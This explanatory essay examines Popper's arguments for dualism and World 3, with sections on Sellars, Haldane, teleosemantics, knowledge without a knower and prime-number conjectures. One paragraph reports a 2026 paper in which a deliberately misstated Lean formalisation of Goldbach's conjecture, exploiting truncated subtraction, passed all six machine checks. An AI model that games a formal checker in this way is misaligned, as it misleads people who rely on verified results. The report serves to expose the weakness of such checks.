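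Popper's argument would also rule out a causal theory of perception, although he had told Hayek that he could not rule one out. If the chain from a cat to a word has no natural beginning or end, neither does the chain from a cat to the sight of a cat.

### The exchange with Sellars

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars replied within a year or so in *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism* (1954), where he took up two points.

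The first concerned a theory Popper had attacked in passing, that physics and psychology are two languages for the same facts. Popper had answered that nobody can translate one into the other, so they must deal with different kinds of facts. Sellars objected that "fact" is a slippery word. If Jones says that we ought to keep our promises, Smith may reply "That's a fact", yet few people would conclude that the world contains moral facts alongside facts such as that the Moon is round. Popper's conclusion follows only if the function of both languages is to describe.

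Popper (1955), in *A Note on the Body-Mind Problem*, replied that it was his opponents who claimed that physics and psychology described the same facts, and that he had only drawn out the consequences of this premise. He was right, and Sellars's objection fails against the argument Popper actually gave.

In his second point, Sellars agreed with Popper that nobody can define "this word is about that thing" in terms of physical causes and behaviour, but he denied that such a sentence describes a relation between a word and a thing. When we tell someone what a word means, he said, we show how people use it by offering another word with the same use. So the lack of a physical definition does not show that a further realm of facts exists, and dualism does not follow.

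Popper answered that he had never argued from what can or cannot be defined. He thought such arguments were nearly always irrelevant, and he publicly took back anything he might have said that depended on one. His thesis, he said, was about what physical theories could explain. This is a fair account of the 1953 paper, which does not discuss definitions of naming. But he agreed that sentences like "this word is about that thing" usually do not describe in the way that "The Moon is round" does. He granted that this was relevant to his thesis but did not explain how.

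Sellars had the better argument here. In the cat argument, Popper treats naming as a relation between Mike and "Mike" and asks what physical relation it could be. If talk of naming does not report a relation, the search was misguided, and its failure is not evidence about minds. Sellars still needed to explain what it is to use a word, since parrots and tape recorders also produce words. But that is a question about how people behave and what rules they follow, and it does not obviously lead to dualism.

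### Haldane's argument and the faulty calculator

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if materialism were true, we could not know that it was. His opinions would be products of his brain chemistry, "determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". Popper discusses the argument in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, another part of *The Self and Its Brain*. He finds an earlier version in Epicurus, who said that a man who thinks everything happens by necessity cannot criticise someone who disagrees, because the disagreement also happens by necessity.

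Haldane himself changed sides. He published "Why I am a Materialist" in 1940 and retracted his old argument in a 1954 article, "I Repent an Error".

Popper also gave up the argument in its original form. A computer obeys the laws of physics and can still work in full accordance with the laws of logic, so obeying one set of laws does not rule out obeying the other. He thought he could repair the argument by asking what happens when a computer goes wrong.

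A pocket calculator with a damaged circuit might show 5 when someone enters 2 + 2. The calculator obeys the laws of physics just as it did before the damage, but its answer is wrong, so the standard that makes it wrong cannot be a law of physics.

Popper develops this in a dialogue between a physicalist and an interactionist. The interactionist asks what standard computers and brains fall short of when they make mistakes. The physicalist first suggests other computers, or textbooks of logic, but those may contain errors too. He then proposes the principles that nearly all logicians accept. This raises the question of whether logicians accept these principles because they are valid, or whether their acceptance is what makes the principles valid. The physicalist sees that the first answer would commit him to abstract standards, so he appeals instead to habits of reasoning that have helped people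 to survive.

The interactionist replies that validity and usefulness are different. An inference is valid if no inference of the same logical form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. For example, one can validly derive "1 = 1" from a rich and useful theory, but this conclusion, though true, is useless. The physicalist might say that logic as a whole is useful, but he has been denying that any such abstract thing exists.

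Popper makes another, weaker argument in the dialogue. Two computers can be built quite differently and both follow logic, while two others can be nearly identical even though only one follows it. He infers that following logic is not a purely physical property. But in 1953 he had himself mentioned two clocks, one mechanical and one electrical, that keep the same time although they work differently. Nobody concludes from this that timekeeping lies outside the physical world.

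The question about mistakes is much harder to answer, at least for a physicalist who denies that abstract standards exist. A milder physicalist, who says only that the physical facts fix all the others, can answer it more easily. He can accept Popper's definition of validity, because whether an inference has a counterexample does not depend on how atoms are arranged. He has to explain why brains reason validly as often as they do, and Popper's interactionist agrees that natural selection and learning are part of the explanation.

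"I do not claim that I have refuted materialism," Popper wrote. He accepted that materialism might be true, but he thought materialists could not claim the support of rational argument, because on their view the standards of argument were an illusion.

Feser (2012) extends the argument in *Popper contra computationalism*. A calculator displays "2" in response to "1 + 1 =" because of its electronics, and would do so even if those marks meant something absurd. If brains work the same way, neurons fire because of their physical properties and never because of what our thoughts mean. But one thought can justify another only through its meaning, so no belief, including belief in materialism, would rest on reasons.

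The calculator is a less helpful example than it looks. The meanings of "1", "+" and "2" do not affect the current when the calculator runs, but they helped to shape its circuits, because the engineers who designed it understood them and wanted correct sums. Nobody designed the brain, so a physicalist who wants to give the same account of thought must find something in nature that can do what the engineers did.

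### Meaning from natural functions

Since the 1980s several philosophers have looked for it in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) starts from the simplest causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. This raises the problem of the ginger cats again, because the theory implies that a thought caused by a fox was about cats *or small foxes* all along, and so Joan has made no mistake.

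Fred Dretske answered by distinguishing what a state indicates from what it has the *function* of indicating. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because earlier hearts pumped blood and natural selection preserved them for it. Similarly, a state may have the function of indicating cats and fail on a particular occasion. This allows for error without appealing to a designer or an interpreter.

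Dretske then faced another form of Popper's difficulty. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, the bacteria have been misled, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, the magnets are working properly. Dretske needed a way to decide which of the two the magnets represent. In 1986 he proposed that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it, so that no fixed set of nearer causes could be what it represents. Critics doubt that this works, and it seems to imply that senses that do not depend on learning can never be wrong.

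Ruth Millikan looked at how a creature *uses* the signal. A frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing moves across its view. This response helped the frog's ancestors to survive because, often enough, food was there. For Millikan, the signal in the frog's brain therefore represents food, rather than the light that reaches the frog's eye or the image it forms there. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly. A call's meaning depends on the circumstances in which the listeners' response would help them to survive.

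Feser replies that appealing to evolution does not help, because a biologist must also choose where the causal series begins and ends. But frogs that struck when food was present left more descendants than frogs that struck at mere patterns of light would have. This comparison does not depend on anyone's interests and gives a reason to single out the food, so the third step of Popper's argument fails for frogs.

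These theories are less successful at saying exactly what the frog represents. On Millikan's account, it is frog food. Karen Neander argued that it is something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes cannot respond to nourishment as such. Others say it is a fly. Some philosophers think such simple cases have no exact answer, and that this is not a problem for the theories because human thoughts are more precise. They may be right, but the theories still need to explain that precision.

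Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the bee's dance both indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees to it, with no separate stages of belief and decision. On her account, a purely descriptive representation is useful only to a creature that can combine it with its goals and infer what to do. Popper ranked description below argument and thought it could exist without argument. If Millikan is right, pure description requires some power of inference, and bees lack both.

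She extends the account to words. Speakers keep using a word because of its effects on hearers, and hearers keep responding as they do because they benefit often enough. In a household with a cat, the function of "Mike" is to direct people to one particular animal, for example when it needs feeding or a visit to the vet. The name stays in use because it does this. Given that history, someone who calls the neighbours' ginger cat "Mike" is making a mistake.

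Popper was right that his machine, taken by itself, does not name the cat. But he did not rule out a causal account of naming, because he considered only the chain of events on each occasion and left out the history that gives a word its use. His own example of the pound note should have made him more cautious, since a note is genuine because of its history.

The same example bears on a well-known objection to Millikan, in which a random collision of particles produces an exact double of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The double would talk just as Davidson did, but on Millikan's theory his words would mean nothing because they have no history. Many people find this conclusion incredible, but Popper could hardly have objected to it, since he said that a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery.

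The theory is still far from complete. Millikan says that speakers copy words whose effects they *wish* to produce, so she also needs an account of wishes. She explains them by the functions of the mechanisms that form beliefs and desires, but for human beings this account remains a sketch.

Logic is a harder test for Millikan's account. She does not equate truth with usefulness, so Popper's "1 = 1" does not refute her. Natural selection and schooling may well explain why people often reason correctly. But they can have acted only on inferences that somebody drew, and there are infinitely many inferences that nobody will ever draw. Each of these is already valid or invalid, and this cannot be due to a history of use, because it has none.

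## Libraries that outlast their readers: knowledge without a knower

An inference can be valid even if nobody ever draws it. In his 1967 Amsterdam lecture, Popper made a similar but bolder claim, that knowledge can exist even if nobody has it. He introduced this claim with two imaginary disasters adapted from his earlier book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*.

Popper imagined two disasters. The first destroys all our machines and tools and wipes out everything people have learned, including how to make and use machines. The libraries survive, and so does our ability to learn from them. Popper thought that after much suffering our world might get going again. The second disaster also destroys the libraries, so our ability to learn from books becomes useless. He thought that civilisation would then not return for many millennia.

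The two cases differ only in their libraries. Popper inferred that what the libraries contain is real, is to some degree independent of us, and affects both our minds and the physical world. He called this one of his standard arguments for World 3, though he claimed only that it might make these points "a little clearer".

People have to learn to read, so a disaster that wiped out all learning would leave the survivors unable to read the books. Popper avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the ability to learn from books survives. Without that ability, a world full of libraries would be hardly better off than a world with none. So the comparison fits his rule that World 3, including the contents of libraries, affects the physical world only through minds.

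### Knowledge without belief

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. By this definition, you know that the last train leaves at midnight if it does leave then, you believe that it does, and you have a good reason to believe it, such as having read the timetable. Popper used the term "belief philosophers" for philosophers who start from people's beliefs and ask what those beliefs are based on. He counted Descartes, Locke, Berkeley, Hume, Kant and Russell among them.

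Popper accepted that people have subjective knowledge, which is a state of mind or a disposition to act, and which may be inborn. One of his examples is "I know you are trying to provoke me." But when an examiner certifies that a thesis is an original contribution to knowledge, she means that it adds something to a body of theories, problems and arguments, not that anybody is in a particular state of mind. Popper called this body objective knowledge. It can include theories that nobody ever knew in the traditional sense, which requires that what is known be true. If Einstein was right, Newton's theory is false, so nobody ever knew it in that sense, yet it would be odd to leave it out of a history of scientific knowledge.

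Popper defended three main theses in the lecture. The first was that the traditional theory of knowledge is irrelevant to science, because scientific knowledge is not knowledge in the sense of "I know". The second was that philosophers should instead study problems, theories and arguments, along with the books and journals that contain them. The third, which he drew from wasps and their nests, was that one learns more about scientists from their theories than about the theories from the scientists.

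Popper's evidence was what scientists do. They try to understand a theory, look for alternatives, propose tests, derive one theory from another and criticise their own latest solutions. None of this requires them to believe the theory, and they can doubt it or criticise it without doing both. Popper conceded that scientists act on guesses about which line of research will be fruitful, and that such a guess is a subjective belief. This concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because some of these guesses are better founded than others, and to ask which ones is to ask the belief philosophers' question about science.

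Popper also accused the British empiricists of confusing truth with evidence. On his admittedly sweeping reading, they treated "this is true" and "our senses give us sufficient reason to believe this" as equivalent. But we often lack sufficient reason to believe either a statement or its denial. If truth were the same as sufficient evidence, neither would be true, and the empiricists would have to give up the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its denial must be true. Popper thought Brouwer, who gave up the law, was the first to notice this. The argument works against anyone who equates truth with evidence, but not against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which lists truth and justification as separate conditions.

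Popper thought that the preoccupation with belief had done damage well beyond philosophy. He had argued for thirty-three years against treating probability as a measure of our own uncertainty, and he complained that this view had spread into quantum mechanics and the theory of entropy.

### Books nobody reads

Most of Popper's opponents agreed that there are theories and books, but said that these only express somebody's mental states or serve to produce similar states in others. They could explain the surviving libraries as records of what people used to think, which lead the survivors to think it again. Popper needed an example of knowledge that had never been in anyone's mind to answer them.

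Popper found an example of knowledge without a knower in tables of logarithms. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10³ = 1,000, and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.30103. Before pocket calculators, people used such tables to turn multiplication into addition. Popper imagines that a computer calculates a set of tables to fifty decimal places and prints them. Libraries receive the volumes, but readers find them too cumbersome, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Each figure is still a claim about a number. If the machine printed a wrong digit in the fortieth place, that entry would be false, even if nobody ever believed it or found the mistake.

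This fits poorly with what he wrote in 1953, when he credited a machine's descriptions to its designer. By that standard, the tables express the knowledge of whoever programmed the computer. But the programmer knew only a method and had never thought of most of the figures. The figures do follow from what the programmer knew, but countless theorems that nobody has yet derived also follow from familiar axioms, and it would be strange to say that somebody already knows those.

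Popper supported the example by comparing books to nests. A wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left, and a bird's nest is a bird's nest even if no bird ever lives in it. Likewise, he said, a book is still a book if nobody reads it. That seems right, since abandoning a nest does not change who built it or what for. But the comparison fits the tables less well, because wasps built their nest, while nobody worked out the figures in the tables.

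Popper had a better comparison for that, a nesting box in his garden. For some years the birds seemed not to notice it. Then some blue tits inspected it carefully and began to build, but soon gave up. Although no bird had made the box, it either suited blue tits or didn't before any of them looked inside.

Popper concluded that something is a book if somebody could, in principle, understand it, and he refused to require more. He imagined that the human race had died out and that its civilised successors, perhaps visitors from space, found the unread tables and deciphered them. Objective knowledge, on this account, still depends on a possible knower, though not an actual one. A box is a nesting box only for creatures of a certain size and habits, and a book is likewise a book only for creatures with certain powers of understanding.

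### Paper, ink and content

The log tables are a good argument against the view that books merely express or produce mental states. Both they and the two disasters are much weaker arguments against physicalism. The world with libraries contains a vast quantity of printed paper that the other world lacks, and ink on paper affects eyes, which affect brains. A physicalist would therefore expect the two worlds to have physically different outcomes.

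Popper could have improved the comparison by adding a control. If the libraries held the same quantity of paper and ink, but with the letters in random order, the survivors would presumably do no better than with no libraries. Yet civilisation could recover if the shelves held only translations or microfilms, even though the marks would look quite different. So it seems to be the content of the books that matters.

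The physicalist can accept this without going beyond physics. A brass key and a plastic card differ in shape and material but can open the same hotel door, because each works with some mechanism in the lock. Similarly, the physicalist can say that an English textbook and its German translation share a tendency to produce, in people with suitably trained brains, behaviour that leads to working pumps and dynamos. Popper therefore needs a further premise, that the content of the books helps to explain the recovery in a way that no account of paper, ink and brains could replace. The two disasters do not support this premise.

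They may not even concern World 3 in the way he supposed. Popper says in the same lecture that there are theories and arguments "in themselves" that nobody has produced and perhaps nobody ever will. If a theory can belong to World 3 before anyone thinks of it, then Newton's theory can presumably belong to it after the last copy of the *Principia* has burned. World 3 would then contain the same theories after both disasters, and only their embodiments, which are in World 1, would differ.

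Popper's imagined disasters are more effective against the belief philosophers, who treat knowledge as a kind of belief. If only the libraries survive, nobody believes Newton's theory or has any reason to believe it, but the books still contain something well worth calling knowledge.

### A planet that was not there

In a review of *Objective Knowledge*, the mathematician Ulf Persson (2012) raised a problem for Popper's broad definition of a book. The Library of Babel, in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, holds books containing every possible arrangement of letters. Persson asks whether all knowledge would then already exist.

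Popper might have said that in one sense it would, since he believed in theories that nobody has produced. But the Library of Babel would be useless to the survivors of a disaster. For every correct table of logarithms it holds a huge number of faulty ones, and a reader who did not already know the answers could not tell from the shelves which to trust. A real library is valuable largely because people have thrown so much out. Popper described how they do this with a formula that he called somewhat oversimplified:

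P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

People start from a problem (P₁) and propose a tentative theory (TT). They then try to eliminate its errors by criticism or experiment (EE). This leaves them with a new problem (P₂), which they usually did not foresee.

The planet Mercury provides an example. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was moving round faster than Newton's theory allowed. The excess is about 43 seconds of arc a century, where a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree. To solve this problem, Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet, soon known as Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury from inside its orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan during eclipses and watched for it to cross the face of the Sun. A few thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. This raised a new problem, whether Newton's law of gravity was itself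 wrong.

Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, accounted for the missing 43 seconds without an extra planet. It also implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds, twice the figure derived from Newton's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as Popper's model of a risky prediction, because a failure would have refuted the whole theory. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues photographed the stars around the Sun during the eclipse of 1919 and found a shift close to Einstein's figure. By then, Einstein had already discovered a problem in his theory that he had not put there. In 1917 he applied his equations to the universe as a whole and found they implied that it could not stand still, so he added a term to hold it in place.

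Popper believed that this process brings theories closer to the truth even when the new theory is also false. He had tried to define closeness to the truth by comparing the consequences of two theories. Theory B is closer than theory A if B keeps all of A's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either adds true ones or drops some of A's false ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently showed that B can never meet this definition if B is false.

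The proof is short. Let *f* be a false consequence of B.

- Suppose B has a true consequence *t* that A lacks. Then B also implies "*t* and *f*", which is false, and which A does not imply. So B has added a false consequence.
- Suppose A has a false consequence *g* that B lacks. Then A also implies "if *f* then *g*", which logicians count as true because *f* is false. B does not imply this, because B implies *f* and would then have to imply *g* too. So B has lost a true consequence.

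Popper admitted the mistake and hoped that someone would find a better definition. In the Amsterdam lecture he had also suggested a rougher measure of progress: the intellectual distance between the old problem and the new one. By that measure physicists made a lot of progress between 1859 and 1917, as they went from studying a small irregularity in one orbit to asking why the universe does not collapse.

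### Mutation and conjecture

Popper applied his four steps to animals and plants too. An organ or a habit is a tentative solution to a problem of survival, and natural selection eliminates the failures. An eye responds only to the kinds of event it is prepared for, and Popper compared this readiness to a theory about what is worth noticing. He thought that knowledge grows as species adapt, by selection rather than instruction. We invent our theories, and some of them are eliminated. The main difference is that an amoeba dies with its mistaken expectations, whereas a scientist can give up a mistaken theory and survive.

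Gregory Currie published a critique of Popper's evolutionary theory of knowledge in 1978. Nanay (2011), in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy*, uses letters and lectures to show how much trouble the comparison with natural selection gave Popper himself. In natural selection, organisms first vary, and then some survive and reproduce better than others. The variation is random in the sense that mutations do not occur because they would be useful. Popper at first said much the same about scientific conjectures and held that logic does not apply to how people arrive at them.

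When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, he was reusing a solution that had worked before, not guessing at random. In 1846 he had attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unknown planet, and astronomers had found Neptune almost exactly where he told them to look. Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos argued in the 1960s that scientists generally work this way, revising their theories in response to objections. Nanay thinks that Lakatos and others changed Popper's mind. By 1965 Popper was writing that trials are not completely random, because an organism learns from its mistakes.

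Popper kept the comparison with evolution and looked for ways in which mutations, too, might be less than completely random. He proposed, among other things, that two kinds of gene undergo selection in different ways. His friend Peter Medawar, a biologist, repeatedly advised him not to publish this. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, told him he was not happy with Popper's treatment of natural selection. According to Nanay, Popper had first used Darwin to understand science but ended up using science to correct him.

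Another common objection is that theories do not die when they fail a test. Physicists kept Newton's theory for more than fifty years after Le Verrier's report. Nanay has a good reply. Natural selection does not require sudden death either, since it is enough that some organisms leave more offspring than others.

The difficulty about random variation is more damaging to the idea of knowledge without a knower. Evolution doesn't require anyone to understand the problem being solved, whereas Le Verrier understood his problem and proposed Vulcan because he remembered what had worked before. If the growth of science depends on people who learn from earlier failures and successes, it is hard to see why a theory of that growth should leave them out.

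### Putting the knower back

Susan Haack (1979), in *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject*, argued that Popper could not leave people out of his theory of knowledge, because he was a fallibilist. Fallibilists hold that we can always be mistaken. Migotti (2018), in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism*, sets out Haack's reasoning about what this means. If it means that any statement could be false, it is wrong, because 7 × 8 = 56 could not be false. If it means that any statement *is* false for all we know, then we know nothing, which is scepticism. Haack's solution was to treat fallibilism as a claim about people. Somebody can believe that 7 × 8 is 54, even though it is necessarily 56. A fallibilist theory of knowledge must therefore include people and their liability to error.

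Popper could reply that World 3 contains many errors whether or not anyone knows of them, such as the wrong digit in the unread tables. But fallibilism involves more than the existence of falsehoods. It also includes a fact about us, that we have no method guaranteed to find them all.

Haack also argued from Popper's best-known doctrine, that a scientific theory must be refutable. Popper sometimes treated this as a point about the theory's logical form. At other times he said that scientists should test their theories severely and give up those that fail instead of patching them up. This second version is a rule for people to follow, and Migotti reports that Haack thought Popper ultimately preferred it. Popper's treatment of Marxism supports her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that Marxism began as a testable theory and that its followers turned it into an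 unscientific dogma by adjusting it whenever its predictions failed.

Popper replaced knowing and believing with a list of activities, but every activity on the list still involves a scientist. "S tries to think of criticisms of *p*" has a subject, just as "S knows *p*" does. He did not eliminate the subject but replaced one who believes with one who criticises, which may well be an improvement.

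Haack's *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?* (2019), written in 1980 for a workshop organised by Donald Campbell, compares Popper with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi held that scientists cannot decide by formal rule whether to take an apparent refutation seriously or attribute it to a hidden fault in the experiment. In his view, this judgement is a skill that nobody can write down completely, and young scientists learn it by working with experienced ones.

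If Polanyi was right, Popper was too optimistic about the surviving libraries. The survivors would have all the textbooks but nobody to learn from, so they would have to work out for themselves how to blow glass, grind a lens or tell a bad reading from a surprising one, as people once did without textbooks. Popper allowed for "much suffering", so he may have expected something like this, but the amount of suffering would then roughly reflect how much knowledge had never been in the books.

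In *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016), Zuzana Parusniková argues that Popper never managed to combine the autonomy of knowledge with the creative role of the person who criticises it. She thinks his effort to free knowledge from the subject undermined the criticism that makes knowledge grow, and so suppressed the most interesting part of his own philosophy.

Some passages in the lecture fit her description. Popper says that World 3 affects even the most original thinker far more than any thinker can affect it. But he also attacks Hegel for treating individuals as mere instruments of the spirit of their age, and he insists that everything depends on the "give and take" between people and their work. So the charge that he neglected the critic is not quite fair. He did, however, describe World 3 in two ways that are hard to combine. He compared scientists to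 masons building a cathedral, and masons add stones that were not there before. But if theories that nobody has thought of already belong to World 3, a scientist who thinks of one discovers part of World 3 rather than adding to it.

Alan Musgrave, a former research assistant of Popper's, has defended the separation of knowledge from states of mind while giving states of mind a larger role. In *Responses* (2006), he points out that "belief" can mean either an act of believing or what someone believes. Philosophers usually assume that a reason for believing something must also show that it is true, or at least probable. Musgrave calls this assumption justificationism and rejects it. He argues that scientists who have tried hard to refute a theory and failed have a good reason to believe it for the time being, even though they have not shown that it is true.

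He makes the same distinction about perception in reply to Currie, who had argued that an experience can justify an assertion because of its content. Suppose you see what looks like an owl in flight, but it is really a stuffed pigeon that somebody has thrown. Your experience causes you to believe that there is an owl and gives you a reason to believe it, but it doesn't support the statement that there is an owl, which is false. In *Experience and perceptual belief* (2009), Musgrave says that Popper's many critics on this point have missed the distinction because they take justificationism for granted.

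Most of Popper's followers disagree with Musgrave, since they reject justification altogether and see no need for a theory of reasonable belief. Musgrave quotes Volker Gadenne's objection that this leaves them with no more reason to believe a statement than its opposite. Musgrave and Gadenne seem to have the stronger argument. Persson recalls Popper saying that he would tell you without hesitation that the hand in his pocket had five fingers, but would take it out and count if a friend's life depended on the answer. Popper considered how sure he felt a matter of psychology, but whether he *ought* to count again is a different question, and an engineer faces it whenever she decides whether to trust a calculation.

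However, Musgrave's defence includes the claim that "contents or propositions are not causes". In his view, an experience or an act of believing causes people to believe or do something, never the content by itself. Popper came close to agreeing in the Amsterdam lecture, where he remarked that recursive functions could have influenced Brouwer only through Brouwer's own acquaintance with them. If Musgrave is right, the printed pages and the survivors' reading of them rebuild civilisation after the disaster, and the contents of the books are what the survivors learn. This account still allows the unread tables to be true or false whatever anybody thinks, but it leaves Popper without the premise he needed to show that the contents themselves had made the difference.

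## Prime numbers: made by people, yet full of discoveries

The figures in the unread tables of logarithms are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks of them. Popper believed the same of arithmetic in general, although he also thought people had made the numbers. He called this combination the *autonomy* of World 3, and described it in the Amsterdam lecture as "almost crucial". His standard examples came from the whole numbers.

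### What follows from counting

Popper thought that people made the whole numbers, whereas the mathematician Leopold Kronecker reportedly said that God made them and that all the rest was the work of man. Somebody invented counting, and children still have to learn it. Its main rule is that every number has a next one.

Once people can count, some facts follow that they did not choose. You can lay out twelve stones in three rows of four, but thirteen stones make equal rows only if you put them all in one row or give each a row of its own. Thirteen is therefore a *prime number*, a number greater than 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. Nobody could have chosen to make thirteen stones fit into three equal rows, but people did choose the definition of a prime. In the eighteenth century some mathematicians counted 1 as a prime, and their successors dropped it because many theorems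 are easier to state without it.

Popper compared this with the way a path arises in the jungle. An animal breaks through the undergrowth to reach water, others take the same track because it is easiest, and in time there is a path that none of them planned. Even a carefully planned garden has possibilities and problems that the gardener never thought of. He added that the autonomy of World 3 is only partial. New problems lead people to invent new things, such as recursive functions, and these also have unplanned properties.

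Primes become rarer as one counts higher. There are 25 below 100, 168 below 1,000 and 1,229 below 10,000, so the proportion falls from a quarter to about an eighth. One might expect them to run out eventually. Euclid proved around 300 BC that they never do:

1. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them all together and add 1.
2. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it exactly.
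3. The smallest number greater than 1 that does divide it must be prime, since otherwise something smaller would divide it too.
4. That prime is missing from the list, so no finite list contains all the primes.

For example, if the list is 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. Both are primes that are not on the list.

In the Michigan lecture Popper compared the number sequence with DNA and with Mount Everest. In each case curious people investigate something they only partly know, the results may surprise them, and others can check what they find. The comparison is fair in these respects, but Everest existed before anyone explored it, whereas Popper thought that people made the number sequence.

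### Goldbach's conjecture

Popper's example of a fact about primes that is hard to discover comes from Christian Goldbach, who wrote to Leonhard Euler about it on 7 June 1742. In its modern form, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The first few cases are easy:

- 4 = 2 + 2
- 6 = 3 + 3
- 8 = 3 + 5
- 10 = 3 + 7 = 5 + 5
- 12 = 5 + 7

The number 100 can be written as the sum of two primes in six ways, including 3 + 97 and 47 + 53. Euler replied to Goldbach that he regarded the conjecture as "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it".

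Computers have since confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. That is strong evidence, but similar evidence has misled people before. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This first fails at n = 906,150,257.

Mathematicians have proved results weaker than Goldbach's conjecture. Chen Jingrun showed that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. But the conjecture itself was "still wide open" in September 2026, according to *Computational results on sums of a prime with squares or cubes* (2026), and remains open in early December. A theorem about it in *Landau's problems through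 ratios of L-functions* (2026) depends on an unproved hypothesis about the functions used to study primes.

In *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026) say they prove the conjecture in a few pages. They argue by induction from one even number to the next, but the statement they use describes how the number of prime pairs behaves as the even numbers grow without limit. The proof fails because such a statement is neither true nor false of any single even number, so it cannot serve as a step in the induction.

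A stranger "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture appeared on 4 December. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of the conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's whole numbers include no negative ones, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. By using a difference of this kind where the conjecture requires an exact sum, Karazoupis made 3 and 3 pass as a suitable pair for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six checks. The computer had checked the formula correctly, but the formula did not state Goldbach's conjecture. The case illustrates Popper's distinction between a string of symbols and what it states.

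### Fermat's last theorem

In 1967 Popper used another unsolved problem to illustrate the difference between subjective and objective knowledge. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Popper's example of subjective knowledge was someone who knows that the theorem has not been proved but believes that it will be. His example of objective knowledge was the remark that, given the present state of the subject, the theorem might be undecidable.

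Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but a referee found a gap in it. Wiles saw how to close the gap on 19 September 1994, two days after Popper died, and the proof was published the next year. It relies on a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms, neither of which appears in Fermat's equation. Mathematicians first suspected this connection in the 1950s, and the people who invented counting and powers did not put it there.

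If Goldbach's conjecture were shown to be "undecidable", to use Popper's word, in the sense that the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute it, that would show it was true. This is because if the conjecture is false, some even number is not the sum of two primes, and anyone with enough time could establish this by trying every possible pair. The same held for Fermat's last theorem before it was proved. Gödel had already proved that some truths about numbers cannot be derived from the axioms, which is what one would expect if we did not make the facts about numbers.

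### A sequence with no end

Popper also used the whole numbers to argue against people who say that only thoughts and brain processes are real, and that the content of a thought is just an aspect of them. The sequence of whole numbers never ends, so nobody has thought of every number in it and nothing physical embodies all of it, yet people make discoveries about it.

A physicalist can reply that the rule for going on to the next number is short enough for a brain or a small computer to hold. This reply is good but incomplete, because any actual computer will run out of memory and any person will die. Physically, each behaves like a device that counts up to some enormous number and stops. If we say that it follows a rule *without* end, we are describing what it would do if nothing interfered, and the physicalist then has to explain what makes that description correct.

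Popper also assumed that nothing physical is infinite. If space goes on forever, or if any length can be divided without limit, then the world has enough places to match one to every number. Physicists have to determine whether space is like that, and Popper gave no reason to think they will find that it isn't.

He extended the argument from numbers to theories by proposing to treat a theory's content as the set of all its logical consequences. One good reason for this is that textbooks often replace Euclid's postulate about parallel lines with a simpler one, and since the same theorems follow, it seems natural to say that the theory is the same. Another is that it allows a theory to contain more than its inventor ever thought of. Special relativity has consequences that Einstein did not think of in 1905, and it may have others that nobody will ever think of, so Popper concluded that the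 theory could not be merely an aspect of Einstein's thinking. Because every theory has infinitely many consequences, no theory has a complete embodiment either.

The proposal has the odd result that most of a theory's content is worthless, since any theory that implies that planets move in ellipses also implies that planets move in ellipses or the Moon is made of cheese. More seriously, Popper's comparison of scientists with masons building a cathedral fails here too. When Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, he added nothing to the content of arithmetic, because the theorem was already part of it. Popper therefore needed to distinguish what a theory contains from what people have found in it.

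### Plato, Bolzano, Frege and Gomperz

Popper credited Plato with discovering World 3 and with seeing that people try to grasp its objects and use them to explain things. He rejected nearly everything else in Plato's account. Plato held the Forms to be divine, and in the *Phaedo* he explained a thing's beauty only by its sharing in absolute beauty. Popper complained that this fills World 3 with concepts to gaze at like stars, rather than theories to criticise and improve. He thought Plato's example had led philosophers to worry too much about the meanings of words. The primes support his view, since a prime can be defined in one line and the difficulty lies entirely in finding out which statements about primes are true.

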